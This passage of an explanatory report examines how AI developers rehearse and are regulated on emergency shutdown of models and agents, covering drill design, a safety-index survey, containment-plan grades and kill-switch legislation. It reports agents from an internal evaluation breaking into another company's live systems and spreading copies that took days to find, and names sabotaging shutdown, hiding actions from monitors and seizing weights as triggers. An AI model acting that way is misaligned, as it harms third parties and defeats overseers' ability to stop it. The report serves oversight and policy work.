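**Drills use computing and staff time that could go into research.** The 3 a.m. drill would be fairly cheap, at about $8,900. If each agent needs one chip at $3 an hour, running about 200 agents for 90 minutes costs $900, and a day's work for eight people at $1,000 each adds $8,000. Four such drills a year would cost about $36,000, less than the $50,000 assumed earlier for one needless stop.

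Stopping a large training run is expensive because thousands of chips stand idle while it restarts. Grance and colleagues suggest combining tests with ordinary work. Engineers can do this by using the emergency procedure, and timing each step, when a run has to stop for maintenance anyway.

Company-wide events are much more expensive. DiRT takes time from hundreds of Google staff over several days and has occasionally cost the company revenue. *Weathering the Unexpected* argues that DiRT is worth the expense but doesn't estimate the losses it has prevented. The article recommends starting with simple tests and a few willing teams, which is also the easiest way for an AI developer to find out whether larger tests would be worthwhile.

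**Drills can cause the harm they are meant to prevent.** The Chernobyl disaster of 26 April 1986 began with a test of a backup power source for the coolant pumps, as O'Reilly's *Minimize Blast Radius* notes. Operators ran the test at a much lower reactor power than the plan required, with some automatic protections switched off. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the control rods briefly raised the power because of their design.

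A drill plan should therefore list the conditions for starting, and the person who can abort the drill should cancel it if they aren't met. Protections that would contain a mistake should stay on. The 3 a.m. drill switches off an automatic stop, but only for agents that have no real credentials and expire on their own.

The procedure for aborting a drill needs testing too. Google's *Emergency Response* describes a test in which staff blocked access to one database out of a hundred. Within minutes, users inside and outside the company lost access to important systems. Staff aborted the test immediately, but the command to restore access failed because they had never tried it in a test environment. They restored access within an hour using a method they had already tested. Google now requires thorough testing of rollback procedures before tests on that scale.

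Another of Google's tests involved software that retires groups of servers. When the software received the same request a second time, it got back an empty list of machines, interpreted that as every machine in that type of installation, and began wiping them around the world. Engineers switched off the automation and moved the traffic elsewhere within an hour, but took three days to rebuild most of the lost capacity. A command that ends agents should reject an empty list and show how many jobs it will end before anyone confirms it.

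Staff may know the date of a drill and rehearse their answers, in which case a pass means little. An easy first drill is reasonable, since people have to learn the procedure. Google's early tests were safe and some weren't very useful, but the company accepted fewer weak tests as more teams joined. If a team passes the same drill three times, the next should be harder.

Some surprise makes a drill more useful, so the drill team can announce a six-week window but keep the date secret. The team can also exclude the most experienced engineer, as Google does, because a procedure that only one person can carry out will fail when that person is away.

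Managers shouldn't punish people for failing a drill. If a bad result harms someone's career, colleagues will warn one another about drill dates and planners will choose easier scenarios. Google treats failures in its drills as problems to repair in the system. Its teams can't skip a test by claiming that they would pass, but a team that knows its service would fail can skip the test and have the service recorded as having failed.

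Unrepaired faults are the clearest sign that a drill is only for show. A developer should record how many problems each drill found, how many were fixed and how many came back in the next drill. It should also have someone outside the team choose the date and hide the unlisted agent. According to Financial Express, California's governor issued an executive order in September 2026 requesting recommendations on emergency shutdown mechanisms, with continuing independent checks that they work. Outside checkers would learn much more by hiding an agent themselves than by reading the developer's report that it had passed.

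## What AI developers have disclosed and what the law requires

Few outsiders can test a company's emergency drills themselves, so most have to judge its readiness from what it publishes. AI developers publish very little about their drills, and the clearest claim that any of them has run a live one is a ticked box in a survey. Laws increasingly require developers to plan for emergencies but rarely require them to test those plans.

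### Nine companies and one survey question

The survey is part of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from new technology, gathers public documents and survey answers twice a year, and a panel of independent experts uses them to grade AI companies. For the Summer 2026 edition, it asked companies which of five emergency measures they had in place:

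1. **Rollback.** The company can return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, and has successfully tested this in the last 12 months, including on internal copies.
2. **Restriction.** It can quickly tighten safeguards or remove abilities such as web browsing worldwide, and has tested this in the same period.
3. **Drill.** It has held at least one "full live emergency response drill/simulation" in the past 12 months.
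4. **Plan.** It has a formal plan with a threshold for triggering the response, a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster.
5. **Government contacts.** It has a 24-hour communication protocol with the relevant agencies for particular risks, such as biological or cyber threats.

| Company | Answer |
|---|---|
| Z.ai | Ticked all five |
| OpenAI | Chose "Other" and described its procedures in its own words |
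| Anthropic | Chose "Other" and linked to its policies |
| Google DeepMind and Meta | Returned the survey, but the published table shows no answer to this question |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI | Did not return the survey |

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, was the only one of the nine to claim a live drill. It gave no dates, times or results, but the institute had not asked for any. The claim may well be true, because the institute credits Z.ai with some meaningful equipment for responding to incidents, and the company reported more than ten technical staff at its safety centre. A team of that size could run a duty roster but would have little time for other work. Z.ai also publishes the weights of many of its models, and a rollback can't reach copies that others have downloaded.

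OpenAI wrote that it can roll back models and restrict their functions worldwide, and that it has formal plans, thresholds for escalation and staff on call. As proof, it cited its withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. A rollback of a live product under pressure is better evidence than a rehearsal, but this one doesn't meet the institute's standard. It took about 24 hours, twice the limit. OpenAI's other answers mention work it published in early May 2026, so the rollback was also more than 12 months old when the company answered. OpenAI did not claim to have held a drill.

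Anthropic referred the institute to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is its main policy on severe risks, and to two other sources. Anthropic did not say which of the five measures it had implemented. A policy can show that a company intends to hold exercises, but the institute had asked what companies had already done.

The missing answers from Google DeepMind and Meta are hard to interpret because the institute let companies skip questions that were difficult or inconvenient. A missing answer could mean that the company has never held a drill, that its lawyers objected, or that nobody had time to ask the operations team, so it would be wrong to count either company as having said no.

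### What the answers leave out

The wording of the question explains some of the vagueness. The first item combines several claims, so a company that had rolled back its public model in six hours but never tested its internal copies could not honestly tick it. The third item, by contrast, is too loose. The institute didn't define "full" or "live", and a company could count a discussion around a table as a "simulation".

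All the answers are also self-reported. The institute did not check them against logs before publishing them, and readers have no way to do so.

The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, more than five weeks before OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's live systems. In its answer to the institute's survey, OpenAI had described escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations. In August it said it still had to clarify who could pause or terminate activity. The two statements don't necessarily conflict, because the survey answer was mainly about deployed models and the attack came from an internal evaluation. Still, readers of the survey could not have predicted that OpenAI would need ten days to find the last running copy of a group of models.

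Z.ai and OpenAI gave much the same answers in the Winter 2025 edition. Z.ai made all of these claims, which the Future of Life Institute listed as seven separate capabilities. OpenAI's text was almost identical to its summer answer and used the same example. In winter it wrote that it had used its rollback mechanism "within the last year", and by summer it had changed this to "last year". The change kept the sentence accurate, but OpenAI had not replaced the example with a more recent one.

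Survey participation has not improved. Five of the eight companies in the winter edition responded, according to Fortune (2025), and five of nine responded in the summer.

Overall grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* are a poor guide to companies' drills. The winter edition (2025) gave Z.ai 1.12 points, a D, on a scale where an A is worth 4. By summer its score had fallen to 0.88, a D-, even though it had again ticked every emergency measure. Anthropic came first both times, though it ticked none of those measures in the summer. Each overall grade covers dozens of indicators, from watermarks to military contracts, so the individual answers are more useful for judging whether a company can stop its agents.

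### Promises to rehearse

In December 2023, OpenAI promised regular "safety drills" in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. The Safety Advisory Group was to call for the drills, with once a year as the recommended minimum. Staff would practise default responses to fast-moving emergencies, including how to cope with commercial pressure. OpenAI dropped the section on drills when it revised the framework in April 2025. Outsiders can't tell whether the company held any in the 16 months between.

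Anthropic made a more specific promise in October 2024, in the second version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It undertook to write procedures for three kinds of incident and to run exercises to make sure it was ready:

- pausing training because a model has reached a capability threshold
- responding to a security incident involving a model's weights
- responding to severe jailbreaks or other vulnerabilities in a deployed model, including by restricting access in an emergency

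Anthropic faced an emergency of the last kind in June 2026, when the US government ordered it to restrict Fable 5. An exercise report dated before the order would have shown whether staff had practised cutting off a public model and whether they had noticed that they couldn't check users' nationality.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and weakened its commitments on pausing. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to reverse that change, and reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. The version in force may no longer contain Anthropic's 2024 promise to hold exercises, so anyone relying on that promise may want to check.

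A company that refuses to commit in advance to pausing still needs a working way to do it, because its own staff may decide to pause or a government may order it to. But if a company drops such a commitment, its staff are less likely to rehearse a pause that management no longer expects to order.

The other large developers' frameworks deal more with thresholds and decisions than with rehearsal. Google DeepMind told the institute that it had fully implemented every policy, process and safeguard that its Frontier Safety Framework currently requires. But that framework mainly covers how the company will respond when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, and a company can comply fully with it without testing an emergency stop. The institute found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of senior executives.

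Meta and Anthropic described their frameworks as "substantially implemented". The institute had asked companies that chose this answer to name the unfinished parts, but the published table contains no list from either. OpenAI said its implementation was still in progress. An outsider can't tell from these answers whether the parts needed in an emergency work.

xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 is unusually direct about shutdown. The company wrote that it would temporarily shut a system down completely if letting it run would materially and unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a catastrophe. That commits xAI to an action, but it doesn't show that staff have practised it. The institute also criticised xAI for having no procedure that connects a breached threshold to a decision about deployment. A responder at xAI might therefore know what the company intends to do in a catastrophe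 without knowing when to start.

### The government's tabletop exercise

AI companies and the US government have jointly rehearsed responding to an AI security incident. On 13 June 2024, the Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held its first tabletop exercise on such incidents. More than 50 AI experts from government agencies and companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, spent four hours discussing a simulated attack on a system that used AI. CISA used the lessons in a January 2025 guide on how companies and agencies should share information about AI security incidents.

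An exercise like this can reveal that a company has no phone number for the right official, or that two agencies both expect to take charge. Like any tabletop exercise, it can't show that the participating companies can shut down a model.

The scenario was also an attack on an AI system. A new exercise could instead start from the situation of July 2026, with one company investigating a break-in and another not yet aware that its own agents are responsible.

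### Guidelight's grades for containment plans

In August 2026 Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that promotes safe practices in advanced AI, graded the public evidence on how Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI would contain a model that tried to escape human control. According to Inc. Russia, Guidelight defines a containment plan as a protocol, written in advance, that takes effect when staff detect such an attempt. It sets out which permissions to revoke, who may keep working with the model and on what terms, and when to shut the model down completely.

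Guidelight assessed six priority practices from its own standard, according to Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026). They include logging and monitoring what AI systems do inside the company, having independent parties check the controls, and suspending a system after a rise in flagged behaviour, often called circuit-breaking. The rise itself triggers the suspension, so the company doesn't have to prove that any one alert is real.

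OpenAI came first, with 3 points out of 5. Guidelight credited it for pausing or stopping work, including internal development and training, after several security incidents, and for describing steps it would take before restarting. OpenAI had still not published a formal plan for future incidents. Anthropic and Meta scored lowest on whether they had published a containment plan.

In response, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company has a process for restricting permissions, pausing work or taking a model offline, and has used it. Google objected that the grades don't reflect all its safety measures, but didn't answer when asked whether it has an unpublished containment plan. Meta also wouldn't say whether it has one, and referred to its system for assessing risk.

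Guidelight used only public material, so a low grade doesn't show that a company has no plan. Anthropic, for example, could have an excellent unpublished plan and still come last. Assodigitale makes the same point and adds that the grades measure how far outsiders can verify a company's procedures.

Grading companies on public evidence can also favor those that have had serious incidents. Steven Adler, Guidelight's chief scientist and a former safety researcher at OpenAI, links OpenAI's higher grade to the Hugging Face attack, after which the company disclosed much more about how it isolates misbehaving models. OpenAI gained credit for stopping work that it had to stop because its earlier controls had failed. A competitor with better controls and no serious incidents would have had fewer stops to describe. Publishing the results of drills would give companies evidence to show without first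 having an accident.

Companies also have a legal reason to say little. According to Inc. Russia, Lily Li, a lawyer who specialises in privacy and AI, told reporters that a company could face claims of misleading advertising if it made very specific public commitments and failed to keep them. This is much less of a concern for records of past events, such as a report on a drill and what went wrong in it, because they don't promise anything about future drills.

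### A duty to plan and a duty to test

Legislators can require a developer to be able to stop its systems, to have a written emergency plan, or to test either regularly. The table lists the main rules and bills as of December 2026, with the European rules on automated trading for comparison.

| Rule | Status | What it requires | Regular tests of the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for "high-risk" systems | Law, but the EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 or later | A stop button or similar way to halt the system safely | Testing before sale, but no fixed programme of drills |
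| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice, for the most capable general-purpose models | In force; signing the Code is voluntary | Managing severe risks and reporting serious incidents | No fixed timetable for shutdown drills |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A published framework that covers responding to critical safety incidents | Only if the developer's framework promises them |
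| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | A similar framework, with faster incident reports | Only if the developer's framework promises them |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in a House committee | The ability to slow, suspend or shut down a model | Officials could add them when writing the detailed rules |
| US FRONTIER Act | Bill in a House committee | Plans for severe risks, incident reports and outside review | Would depend on what the reviewers check |
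| EU rules on algorithmic trading | In force since 2018 | The ability to cancel all outstanding orders immediately | Yes, every year |

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a stop button, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. The people overseeing these systems must be able to bring them to a halt in a safe state. Developers must also test the systems against the Act's requirements before selling them, which should include testing the stop mechanism, but these tests can't cover changes made after the sale.

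Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have different duties. They must assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents, and they can follow the Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Code lists withdrawing or recalling a model among the possible responses when its risks become unacceptable. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to order a withdrawal. A developer that has never tried to withdraw a model from every platform in Europe might not find out how long this takes until after it receives such an order.

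The Code's reporting rules may produce better evidence than its planning rules. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity. They must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve it, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must include a timeline, the chain of events, the corrective actions and a root cause analysis, and companies must keep the records for at least five years. A regulator could use a good timeline to work out how long a company took to detect the problem, decide what to do and stop it. But the reports go to the authorities, not the public, and companies have to file them only after a serious incident.

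### State laws in the United States

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, applies most strictly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with very large amounts of computing power. They must publish a framework explaining, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. They normally have 15 days to report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in imminent danger.

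A developer must also follow the framework it has published, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer that voluntarily promises to shut down a live evaluation every quarter as an exercise can be fined for not doing so, while one that writes only that it "maintains incident response capabilities" has committed to hardly anything a court could check. The law therefore gives cautious lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording, the same one Li describes.

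In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to have a way to shut them down fully and promptly before training began. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies on disclosure instead.

New York's RAISE Act is similar to SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. OpenAI took nine days to realise that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face's live systems. Even a short deadline doesn't encourage faster detection if it starts only when the company learns of the incident, so a regulator also needs to ask how long detection took.

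Illinois has gone further with a frontier safety law that brings in outside auditors. But an auditor generally checks a company against its own plan. If that plan doesn't include a live shutdown drill, the auditor may confirm that the company has done everything it promised even though no one has tested the shutdown procedure. A state that wants auditors to assess shutdown procedures should tell them to watch a drill.

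### The proposed federal kill switch

The AI Kill Switch Act is the most ambitious of the American proposals. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to "maintain the technical capability to throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to the summary in Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face.

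Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill would require companies to be able to refuse new requests, cut off users, reduce a model's computing power, disable individual abilities and shut the model down completely. After an incident, the secretary of homeland security could order any of these measures in proportion to the danger, but the companies would carry them out. The bill also covers rollback, as companies could be required to move customers to a backup system or an earlier version.

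An order could follow if a system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its actions from a monitor, or gained unauthorised access to its own weights. Unintended conduct that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage would also qualify. The company would then have to comply as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and records, and confirm that it had complied. Officials could check this by inspecting the company's premises or examining its data.

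Those checks would take place after an emergency order, when a faulty shutdown could already have caused harm. A company could sincerely believe that it maintains the capability and be wrong, as engineers at OpenAI, Facebook and Google have been about other controls. The simplest remedy would be for the Department of Homeland Security to require a live drill in the detailed rules it would have to issue within 90 days of the bill becoming law.

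Another gap in the bill means that, on a strict reading, it would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which preceded it by less than two weeks. The bill applies to models that a company offers to others, and the incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. The attack began in an internal test, and most of the agents ran a model that OpenAI had not released. The government could argue, however, that the agents had left the test once they broke into another company.

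Its financial thresholds leave out smaller developers. The computing used to develop a system must cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and the company must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. A newly released model has no revenue from the previous year, so its coverage may depend on whether officials treat it as a new system or a new version of an old one. If they treat it as new, it could be exempt in the weeks after release, when its developer knows least about how it behaves.

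The fines are large for a company near the threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, or about $1.4 million a day. Ordinary violations could cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, which is nearly 15 days' revenue. A company with a hundred times that revenue could more easily afford to ignore an order.

In late November 2026 the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. If Congress doesn't, he will have to reintroduce it, though from a stronger position, because Democrats have won majorities in both chambers and their House members have elected him caucus chair. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think voters have given the new Congress a mandate to deal with AI, but they say it is unclear what form that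 will take.

A second federal bill could limit what states may do. The FRONTIER Act would require developers of the largest models to publish plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and accept reviews by independent verification organisations. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports, citing the office of Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, that it would bring the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws under federal control. As introduced, the bill would also bar states from imposing new audit and incident-reporting requirements. On 19 November Trahan circulated a summary of a revised version that would let states keep stricter laws, Broadband Breakfast reports, but the revised text had not appeared a week later. Which version becomes law could determine whether states can require shutdown drills that Congress has left out.

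### Traders already have to test their kill switch

Since January 2018, European financial regulators have required firms that trade by algorithm to have an emergency stop and test it regularly. The rules, set out in Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, address the kind of failure that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million. A firm must have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its outstanding orders on every exchange it uses. Its compliance staff must either have direct access to this function or be able at all times to reach someone who does.

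Every year the firm must assess its own systems. As part of this, it must test whether its trading systems and controls, including the kill function, can withstand twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume it handled in the previous six months. The firm's risk managers write a report, its internal auditors, if it has any, check it, and senior management approves it. The firm must then fix any problems found.

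A similar test would suit AI developers. If a company's largest evaluation in the past six months used 20,000 agents, it would have to show that it could stop 40,000. At $3 an hour for each agent's chip, running them for an hour would cost $120,000. Engineers could reduce the cost by replacing most of the agents with small programs that do nothing. The test would then show whether the scheduler can end 40,000 jobs, but not whether staff could find agents that had hidden copies of themselves elsewhere.

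The comparison is limited because cancelling a trader's orders is much simpler than shutting down agents. The exchange has a complete list of the orders and can confirm within moments that they have been cancelled. An AI developer has to make its own list of agents, and it still has work to do after the last one stops.

Trading firms also self-report their tests, but a financial regulator can demand details, and a firm that never ran the test has broken the law even if nothing went wrong. Under most of the AI rules, a developer that has never tested its shutdown procedure is in breach only if it had promised to test it.

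### The evidence to ask for

Customers, insurers, auditors and officials can ask a developer for its records without waiting for better laws, and they can learn a good deal from what it is willing to provide.

| Ask for | A good answer | A weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dated reports of every drill in the past two years | A complete list that includes failed and abandoned drills | One successful example |
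| Measured times | Separate times to detect, decide, act and verify, with the original logs | "Within minutes" |
| Failures found | Each fault, its owner, the date of the repair and the result of the next test | No failures |
| An independent witness | Someone who chose the date, planted a hidden agent or watched the shutdown | Someone who read the company's account afterwards |
| The scope | Named models and data centres, including internal copies, derived models and partners' machines | "Our deployed models" |
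| Real stops and rollbacks | The same measurements, taken during actual incidents | A blog post about one incident |

The list of drills has to be complete because a company can otherwise choose which result to show. Suppose a stop fails half the time and the company tests it four times, with independent results. The chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94%

So even a company with a very unreliable shutdown procedure will almost always have a successful drill to report. An outsider can guard against this by asking to be told about each drill before it takes place. The company then can't leave out failed drills without the outsider noticing, although it can still make the drills too easy.

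Real incidents are a good source of measured response times. OpenAI's accounts of its July and September 2026 incidents show when its alerts arrived and when staff began to stop the agents, which is far more informative than its answer to the survey. The accounts don't make OpenAI look good, but outsiders who punish a company for publishing such details will get fewer of them. Asking competitors for the same measurements is fairer than assuming that a company that has reported no incidents would have done better.

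The witness to a drill needs some independence from its result. A cloud provider that hosts the model can confirm from its own records when the machines stopped, much as an exchange can confirm when a trader stopped trading. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft have also invested in AI developers whose models they host, so their confirmation should only supplement an outside auditor's. The auditor should receive the same fee whether the drill succeeds or fails.

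Employees are another check, because they will know if a recorded drill never happened. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, Anthropic and Meta reported that their whistleblowing policies cover discrepancies between public claims and internal practices. OpenAI did not select that option, but it selected others that might apply, such as pressure to suppress safety concerns. An outsider should ask whether staff can report a false drill record, and take it to a regulator if managers ignore them.

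A company has good reason not to publish a full drill report, because the report describes the emergency route, the credentials that work on it and the places where staff forgot to look. These details could help an attacker or a misbehaving agent. The company can show the full report to an auditor or regulator under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the dates, times, number of faults and number repaired.

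The institute could also improve its question about whether a company has held a drill. The next edition could instead ask on what date staff last ended every running copy of a model, how many copies there were, how long each step took, who watched, and what went wrong. A company that has done this could answer from its records in an afternoon.
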